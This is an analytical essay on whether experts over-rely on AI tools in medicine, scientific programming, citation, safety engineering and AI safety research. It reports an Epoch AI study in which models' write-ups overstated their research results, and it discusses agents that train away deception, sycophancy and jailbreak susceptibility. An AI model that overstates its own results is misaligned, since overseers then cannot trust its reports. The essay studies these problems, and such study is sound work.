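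*Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This acceptance rate in practice is serious, but lower than in most of the experiments.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which is evidence against widespread copying from the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians, so we can infer little from this result about how they would respond when the chatbot is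 wrong.

The strongest reassurance comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, also reviewed by Sánchez, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which could include ones the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Radiologists can do better with a good tool even if its wrong suggestions easily mislead them, because most of its suggestions are right.

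However, physicians can't count on having a good tool. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Physicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of working out either figure themselves.

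## What is known about over-reliance in scientific work?

Researchers can show a radiologist a wrong AI suggestion and record whether she accepts it. Doing the same with a scientist's twenty-page analysis takes far longer, so most of the evidence about scientists is indirect. Surveys and usage logs show habits that make over-reliance likely, such as accepting code because it runs, while retractions and invented references are evidence of published errors. Measuring over-reliance itself requires knowing how many wrong outputs scientists received and how many of those they accepted, and very few studies record both.

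### Following up on a third of requests

Scientists now use AI enough for over-reliance to matter. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. They also reported spending substantial time verifying its outputs. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, so for many scientists AI seems to produce ideas faster than anyone can test them.

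Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output for about a third of their requests. OpenAI's web summary, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, presents this as a sign that scientists stay involved after delegating a task.

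The follow-up rate is a poor measure of over-reliance. If ChatGPT got 20 of 100 requests wrong and scientists followed up on 33, those 33 could include all 20 errors or none of them. A request to shorten a paragraph counts as a follow-up even though it doesn't check the answer. A scientist may also check an answer by running the code on her own computer or opening the cited paper, which her messages wouldn't show. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more scientific expertise. Perhaps they checked more carefully where errors were more likely, or perhaps ChatGPT did worse on those requests and needed more correcting.

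*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that about 45% of the 251 scientists in the study's survey said the time they spent checking or correcting the AI's answers limited its value. These scientists do at least some checking. Nobody knows how many of the other 55% check quickly, how many rarely find anything wrong and how many don't check.

The companies behind both studies sell AI to scientists. The ChatGPT study's three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor, and most of Codreanu's co-authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. Both companies benefit from evidence that their tools save time and that users supervise them, although both also reported a less flattering finding, the burden of checking. Outsiders can do little to check the message data. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) explains that an automatic tool sorted the messages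 and OpenAI's researchers never read them. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could confirm the sorting. The participants had chosen to join a ChatGPT programme for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most researchers.

They estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as productive. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts such estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are the worst at it. The METR trial is a good reason to share his doubt, since developers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

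Some usage data are more reassuring. Anthropic analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude for *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the main finding is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. Scientists therefore seem to choose sensibly which tasks to rely on AI for. They may still miss wrong outputs within those tasks, and a tool that usually does well gives them less reason to check.

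### Accepting code by the screenful

The most detailed evidence on scientists is about programming. Many scientists write code with little training, and a small mistake in an analysis script can change a paper's conclusion. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covers 868 people who program as part of their research. Nearly all worked at US universities, and graduate students were the largest group. Of those who used AI for programming, 64% relied mainly on ChatGPT.

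The researchers asked users to rate statements about how productive AI made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. Less experienced programmers felt slightly more productive with AI (the correlation between experience and perceived productivity was −0.14). So did people who made less use of four standard safeguards: testing code, having somebody review it, keeping a record of versions, and running automatic checks whenever the code changes. The two factors interacted, with experience making little difference to how productive people felt among those who used the safeguards a lot.

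The best single predictor was how many lines of generated code a person typically accepted at once, with a correlation of 0.31. One statement on the scale was about producing more lines of code, which could have explained this correlation on its own, but the correlation was still 0.28 without that statement.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by whether they have validated it. This is plausible and would be worrying, but the number of lines accepted at a time explained only 9.6% of the variation in perceived productivity, and the cause could run the other way. Someone whose tasks suit the tool will get better code, feel more productive and reasonably accept more of it at a time. Some respondents also accepted a long program skeleton intending to rewrite most of it.

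The paper's first version had the title *More code, less validation* and a subtitle about risk factors for over-reliance. The later title is more cautious and fits the data better, because the survey did not measure whether the code was correct or whether anyone accepted incorrect code. Risk factors for over-reliance are still worth knowing, but they do not show how often it happens.

### "It ran"

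In the same survey, AI users were asked to describe one recent task and how they decided the output was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed these accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, and 506 were clear enough to classify.

| How the scientist checked the output | Share of the 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the resulting data | 22.5% |
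| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Many accounts mention more than one check. Relying only on running the code was most common in debugging (31 of 88 accounts, or 35%), followed by data handling (21%), statistical analysis (13%) and mathematical or scientific computing (12%).

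These figures are lower bounds, because people forget what they did or don't bother to write it down. In the same group, 28.7% said they used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically, at least about half the time. Yet only 2.8% mentioned any automated tests for the task they described. Either most of the regular testers didn't mention their tests, or they don't test AI code the way they test their own. The data can't rule out the second possibility, which would matter a good deal.

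Running the code is a good way to check whether a bug has gone away but a poor way to check data handling, which is the most common use. Suppose the biologist has one table with the activity of a gene in six mice and another showing which mice she treated. The activities are 4, 6 and 8 in treated mice M1, M2 and M3, and the same in untreated mice M4, M5 and M6, so the treatment has had no effect. She asks an AI to join the tables by mouse and compare the groups.

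The second table has two small flaws. M3 appears twice because the laboratory sequenced that sample twice, and somebody typed M1 as "M01". A common kind of join keeps only rows that match and repeats a row for every match.

| Flaws in the second table | Rows after the join | Treated average | Untreated average | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | none |
| M3 appears twice | 7 | 6.5 | 6.0 | +8% |
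| M1 typed as "M01" | 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | +17% |
| Both | 6 | 7.3 | 6.0 | +22% |

The code runs without an error in every row of the table, and each result makes a tidy bar chart. With only one of the flaws, she could catch the problem by counting the rows before and after the join, but with both, the count is six each time because the lost mouse and the repeated one cancel out. Reading the code wouldn't help much, since it would be correct for clean tables. She would have to list the distinct mice in each group and notice that a treated mouse was missing.

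Some respondents did more than just run the code. One tested it on two small data files whose correct answers were obvious. This catches many errors, but it would catch the lost mouse only if the scientist had thought to include a mistyped name in a test file.

Just over half of the people who used AI for visualisation judged the result by looking at it, and one wrote that a plot was "literally visually validated". Looking is enough to check the colour of a line, but it can't show whether the plot uses the right data. A bar at 7.3 looks as convincing as one at 6.0, whichever value is correct.

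O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that anyone checks too little, because the right amount of checking depends on the task. They propose classifying checks by whether they bring in evidence from outside the exchange between the scientist and the AI, which is more useful than classifying them as formal or informal. Hand calculations, earlier results and colleagues' opinions provide outside evidence, while running the code, looking at the output and asking the AI to explain itself do not. At most 115 of the 506 accounts (23%) mention an outside check, counting documentation, known results, tests, colleagues, hand calculations and second AI tools. The true figure is lower if any account mentions more than one of these.

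Faulty analysis code in research predates AI tools. The retractions that O'Brien and colleagues cite include a 2015 paper on illness and divorce by Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham, whose code counted people who left the survey as divorced. Other researchers found the error when they couldn't reproduce the result. So a coding error in a 2026 paper is not by itself evidence of over-reliance on AI, and a fair comparison would need the error rate of scientists coding without AI.

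### Confidence that doesn't follow the checks

Each respondent also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. Respondents who reported more or better checks were not detectably more confident in their evaluations, as they should have been if that confidence came from the checking.

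| Compared with confidence in evaluating the output | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | 0.33 |
| Confidence in doing the task alone | 0.30 |
| Number of different checks reported | 0.05 |

The first two ratings were barely correlated (0.02), so together they account for about a fifth of the variation in how confident people were in their evaluations. The number of checks accounts for about 0.25% of that variation.

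People who could do a task alone can reasonably feel able to judge the AI's result. The link between confidence in the AI and confidence in evaluating its output is more troubling. Trusting a tool doesn't make anyone better at finding its mistakes, so if trust raises people's confidence in their own evaluation, some of them are probably relying on that trust instead of checking. Lee and colleagues' survey of workers fits this reading, since it found that confidence in AI went with less critical thinking.

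Measurement noise is another possible explanation. The written accounts are a crude measure of what people did, and "I ran it" might cover ten minutes of careful comparison. This noise would hide a real link between checks and confidence, but it would not create the link with confidence in the AI. Easy tasks might create that link, because the AI is more likely to get them right and their results are easier to judge.

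People with less than about four years of programming experience tended to report more trust in the AI than in themselves, and the reverse was true of those with more experience. Yet experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners, and about as many. They may still check better, since an experienced programmer who "looks at the output" probably knows where to look. If they don't check better, their experience protects the work less than their confidence suggests.

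### References to papers that don't exist

An invented reference is unusually clear evidence of over-reliance, because the AI's output was wrong and the author used it even though a search would have exposed the error within a minute.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, reported in January 2026 that it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 papers (1.1%). Some of these references combined the titles and authors of real papers. In December 2025, it had reported at least one invented reference in 50 of 300 submissions (17%) to another conference, ICLR. That rate can't be generalized to all submissions unless the 300 were chosen at random, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many invented references.

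The NeurIPS count can sound alarming because the papers' authors are experts on the technology that invents references, and the papers had passed peer review. But if the papers averaged 50 references each, only about one in 2,400 was invented. The organisers also pointed out that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

Neither figure is a rate of over-reliance, because nobody counted the invented references that authors caught. For example, two groups of authors could each publish ten invented references. If the first group's older tool had invented 1,000 and the second group's newer tool only 20, the first group would have missed 1% of them and the second 50%. As tools improve, the number of invented references in published papers could fall even if authors get worse at checking.

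The count also covers only the citation errors that are easiest to find. GPTZero's search would miss a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Gautam and Choi's participants likewise kept rechecking names and years, so unsupported claims are probably more common in print than invented references. Counting them would require reading the cited papers.

Attributing such errors to AI is difficult because authors often don't mention that they used it. In a *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, relatively few had used chatbots to prepare manuscripts, and those who had often didn't disclose it (Library Learning Space, 2025). The ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann sees the same gap between use and disclosure in the ChatGPT study, according to 许. Writing and communication made up 27% of the average scientist's research messages (智东西), but authors rarely acknowledge this use, even though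 most journals that allow it require them to disclose it.

Reviewers are supposed to catch what authors miss, and some now use AI too. More than a quarter of the scientists in the ChatGPT study used it to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid. A reviewer using AI might well spot an invented reference, but if the author used a similar model, the reviewer is less likely to catch errors that both models tend to make.

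### When the agent writes the paper

An AI agent that does a whole research project creates another difficulty, because the scientist sees the agent's account of the work before she sees the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested such accounts in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

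Epoch AI could tell that the write-ups were too favorable because it had designed the test and had the human method for comparison. A scientist who uses an agent to look for a new result has neither advantage. She could rerun the experiments, but that might cost as much as the original project.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

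Their verdict is evidence against the agents and mildly encouraging about experts, who didn't accept the work just because it looked finished. But these experts were probably the best-qualified judges in the world for those two questions because they had already done the research, whereas the biologist uses an agent so that she doesn't have to. Two questions is also a very small sample, and both studies concern AI research, where the models have improved quickly and may have improved again since.

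Neither study measured over-reliance, because neither counted how often scientists accepted an overstated result. Ma and colleagues' experiment with label leakage is still the closest to such a count, but it used a half-hour task at a technology company, so its results don't apply directly to laboratory work.

Most of the scientists in O'Brien's survey, which ran in the summer of 2025, were not yet using agents that run code and repair their own errors. These agents can write tests and check their own joins, which might catch the lost mouse more reliably than a tired graduate student. The scientist then has to judge whether the agent tested the right things, because tests that the agent chose, wrote and passed are weak evidence if it misunderstood the experiment.

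### More use and more distrust

Many scientists distrust AI, which might make them less likely to over-rely on it, but use of it among researchers is growing. The publisher Wiley's survey *ExplanAItions* (2025) found that the share of researchers using AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. In a later *Nature* poll, reported in *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals* (2026), almost half of the scientists who responded felt broadly negative towards AI tools, but many felt pressure to use them for fear of being left behind.

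Use and distrust can rise together for several reasons. People who use a tool more see more of its errors and may learn to distrust it. Late adopters may be more sceptical than early ones, which would make the average user warier even if nobody changed their mind. People who feel pushed into using AI may also rely on it without trusting it.

The last possibility makes these surveys less reassuring than they seem. A scientist under pressure to keep up may worry about hallucinations and still have no time to look for them. Lee and colleagues' survey suggested that people decide task by task whether to scrutinise an output, so a scientist who worries about hallucinations in general can still judge that a particular join looks fine and let an error through.

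Most of the scepticism in the *Nature* poll concerned generative tools such as ChatGPT rather than models built for a specific use. This pattern is more encouraging, because scientists who can compare a model like AlphaFold with thousands of experimental structures have good reason to trust it more than a chatbot's unsupported claim. Both polls, however, included only people who chose to answer, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to do so.

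### Producing more and understanding less

The problems discussed so far come from AI mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe a risk that would remain even if the AI's outputs were right.

1. Scientists adopt AI because it promises to overcome human limits, such as lack of time and personal bias.
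2. People who depend on knowledge held elsewhere tend to overestimate how well they understand the subject themselves.
3. AI suits some questions, methods and points of view better than others, so heavy use concentrates research on those.
4. Scientists inside the narrowed field have trouble seeing what is missing from it.

"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" concludes that science could enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less". It compares a field narrowed by AI to a monoculture in farming, which is efficient but easily ruined by a single pest.

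The first premise is the least controversial. In the ChatGPT study by Liao and colleagues, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would complete research tasks faster. But the argument's point about objectivity requires scientists to treat AI as something closer to an unbiased colleague, and expecting it to save time doesn't show that they do.

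The second premise draws on experiments about the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to explain how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. These participants were not scientists judging their own research, so the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study are a better comparison. Three of the eight experts in that study scored zero on questions about what they had just built with an agent. Those scores show low understanding, but an illusion of understanding also requires that people not know their understanding is low.

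One of O'Brien's respondents had used AI to write a function with mathematics they didn't fully understand and, they said, "didn't need to fully understand". They tested it by confirming that it returned the results they expected. Hardwig would accept this, since scientists have always relied on results that most of them can't derive. Messeri and Crockett's worry applies to a scientist who uses the same function and mistakenly believes she could explain it. Nobody has counted how many scientists fall into each group.

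There are now data on the third premise. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers but clustered around fewer topics. Physics World reports that an AI language model identified almost 310,000 AI-assisted papers for the analysis, and that physicists who used AI received an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't.

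If AI causes the narrowing, those numbers also explain why individual scientists wouldn't correct it. Each of them gains papers and citations by using AI where it works, while the loss from neglected questions is shared by everyone. Anthropic's finding that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well is consistent with this.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. AI needs data, so scientists in data-rich fields are more likely to use it, and those fields may have been crowded already. Ambitious researchers may both publish more and adopt new tools sooner. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' study reported a tilt towards safer questions but also more insights from other fields.

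The scientific-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warns that AI could steer everyone towards the same popular topics. According to 智东西, 68% of the scientists in the ChatGPT study used the chatbot to explore or refine ideas. In about 23% of their messages about ideas, they asked it to propose research questions, and in about 71% they brought their own problem or idea. For now, most of the ideas seem to start with the scientists, but an AI that refines thousands of different ideas in the same direction could narrow research just as much.

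The fourth premise is the hardest to test and has the least evidence. It is that scientists will come to believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can handle, and that they will see the tools as having no point of view. The polls count somewhat against the second prediction, since many scientists are openly suspicious of generative AI. Some of Ai2's interviewees worried about this kind of bias. They may still have the blind spot they worry about, though they are less likely to be surprised by it.

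A critic could add that science has survived narrow habits before, such as biologists' focus on a handful of species and whole disciplines' reliance on one statistical test. Messeri and Crockett could reply that those habits did real damage and took decades to correct, and that models from a few companies could spread the same habit across every field at once. On the evidence so far, I think this is a good reason to watch for the effect, but not a strong one to assume it has happened.

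More accurate AI tools wouldn't settle whether experts rely on them too much. A machine-checked proof can be certainly correct and still leave mathematicians with little idea why the theorem is true. That may not matter to an engineer who needs only the theorem, but it is a loss to a mathematician, who usually hopes to learn a method that will work on other problems.

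## What happens when AI tools are used in safety-relevant work?

A biologist who builds next year's experiments on a wrong analysis will probably see them fail and learn that something was wrong. Safety work provides much less feedback. An engineer who leaves a hazard out of the safety analysis for a chemical plant may not learn of the mistake for twenty years, because the accident requires several unlikely events to coincide. The engineer therefore can't tell from twenty years without an accident whether the analysis was complete. If the accident does happen, the harm may far outweigh the time saved by using the AI tool.

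When an error could cause a large loss, an AI tool's output is worth checking even if errors are rare. But experts get little practice at catching rare errors, and when feedback comes late, they have little evidence of how well they catch them. Designers of cockpits and control rooms faced this problem decades before LLMs existed.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers in factories and power stations often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. One of these tasks is to notice when the automation goes wrong.

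People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, and operators don't effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People could also click an "approve" button without noticing what they are approving.

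A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The operator can't redo the decisions in time, so she can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, her judgement isn't a sound basis for accepting them.

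She also expected operators to lose the skills they would need in an emergency. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most training.

Later evidence supports only part of this. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots mostly retained their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported that their thinking skills seemed to be at greater risk. This is somewhat worrying for experts who use AI, because checking an analysis is almost entirely a thinking skill.

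Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

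After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, whichever system they had. This suggests that competing work was a large part of the problem. Experts usually adopt AI tools to free up time for other work, so their situation is closer to that of the people who had to steer while monitoring.

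### Pilots and students in simulators

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens. They used simulated flights to test whether pilots would miss a problem that the automation hadn't reported and whether they would follow an automated message that was wrong.

One message falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a real fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. This may have been a defensible precaution, since a real fire is urgent and an airliner can fly with one engine off, but the pilots could have checked the other instruments, which showed no fire.

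Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Surveys that ask experts whether they checked an output may therefore overstate how much they checked. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

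In *Automation*, Skitka reports a related experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. The students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Participants knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
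|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved people's overall performance but made them much worse at handling the 12 events it got wrong. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on those 12. If a mistake on one of the 12 was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid did more harm than good. That could easily be true in safety work, where the unusual cases that a tool gets wrong may also be the most dangerous.

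The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although their stated trust was too low, they still relied on the aid too much, following nearly four of its six wrong instructions on average. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors.

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions had no effect either. Training people specifically about both kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed unannounced events just as often.

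The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training cannot prevent it. The students' results are compatible with this, since their training reduced one kind of error by only a third.

### A tenfold better tool

These findings have an awkward consequence for tools that improve. Suppose an engineer reviews 5,000 AI outputs a year. The number of wrong outputs that she misses is

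missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

| Tool's error rate | Errors a year | Share she catches | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 50% | 5 |

With her first AI tool, a user stays alert and misses ten errors. Her company then buys a tool that is ten times better and expects her to miss only one. But she now sees so few errors that her attention slips, and she misses five, half as many as before.

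The better tool is still an improvement. Even if she stopped checking altogether, she would miss ten errors, the same as before. But a tool that was only five times better would make 20 errors a year, and if she caught half of them, she would again miss ten. The improvement would save her effort but would not reduce the number of errors she missed.

The 50% figure is invented, but a drop of this size is plausible. In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed to announce six events. Students working without the aid caught 97% of these events, while students using it caught 59%.

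The engineer would also have trouble noticing her own decline. She catches 90 errors a year with the first tool but only five with the better one, and those five could be all the errors the tool made or a tenth of 50. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 500, somebody would have to check about 1,500 random outputs thoroughly and find no errors.

Whether the tool is worth using depends on what the missed errors cost and how many errors the engineer would make without AI. If the tool saves 12 minutes per output, it saves 1,000 hours a year, worth perhaps $100,000. If each of the five missed errors has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, the expected loss is $500,000, more than the time saved is worth. But if the engineer would have made eight equally dangerous errors working alone, the tool saves money and makes the plant safer. Companies need an estimate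 of this unaided error rate before they can decide, and they may well not have one.

### Hazards missing from the list

Engineers use structured methods to work out in advance how a system could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's design section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could stop the coolant and what would happen next. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts instead examine how parts of a system control each other. For each command, such as "apply the brakes", they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it at all, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

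Both methods involve producing long lists of possibilities, which LLMs do quickly. But reviewing a list mainly exposes wrong entries. Suppose a plant has 50 real hazards and an LLM drafts 45 entries, 40 real and five mistaken. After an engineer deletes the five mistakes, every remaining entry is correct, but the list is still missing a fifth of the hazards.

She could estimate how many are missing if she made her own list before reading the LLM's. Suppose she finds 30 real hazards and 24 of them are also on the LLM's list. She has found 60% of the LLM's 40 hazards, so if her chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the LLM found it, she has found about 60% of all hazards:

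estimated total = 30 × 40 / 24 = 50

The expert's list and the LLM's list together contain 46 of an estimated 50 hazards, so about four are missing from both. The true number missing is probably higher, because people and LLMs both tend to find the obvious hazards. The estimate also assumes that the lists are independent, so it is invalid if the expert reads the LLM's list before writing her own.

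Early tests of LLMs in hazard analysis gave mixed results. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that carefully designed human-AI collaboration might outperform human experts. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system and graded its responses. They thought it could be useful to human analysts.

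Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and both mainly tested the quality of the analysis. Neither counted the wrong entries that engineers accepted or the hazards they overlooked because the LLM hadn't listed them. A controlled experiment could measure both kinds of error by giving engineers a system whose hazards a larger team had already identified.

### Which safety proposal is better?

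AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they ask an AI for help. They often have to judge an idea long before anyone can know whether it works, and some of the risks they study concern systems that don't exist yet.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge ideas for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

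Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, and the uncertainty is even larger because many pairs share a proposal. None of the other leading models did clearly better than guessing.

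Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The researchers' own disagreements matter at least as much to anyone who relies on expert review. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements, and higher still when the scores were at least two points apart. In about 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal. Others came from different expectations about which techniques would work, or from giving different weight to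 importance and novelty.

The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and it measures agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The raters also spent only 90 minutes on 15 proposals, about six minutes each, before the discussions. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both scores, and it isn't obvious which would rise more.

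Experienced researchers may also struggle to spot a weak AI proposal by its style. In four fields, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that researchers published later. Experts who didn't know which was which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that human approval doesn't show that work of this kind is correct. If an AI makes the same misjudgement in every study and its reviewers share it, the errors will accumulate unnoticed. A developer could then release a dangerous system based on research that looked sound. They say developers could either train AI on tasks that people can check and predict how it will behave on the others, or break hard tasks into parts that people can judge. The agreement rate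 of 53% supports their premise, though it comes from only ten researchers.

### When there is a score to improve

AI does much better at safety research when a test can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules). An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, see its score on several benchmarks and try again.

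For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

A model that resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

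The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to benchmarks the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of about six hours.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates a method's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The tests on unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the methods worked.

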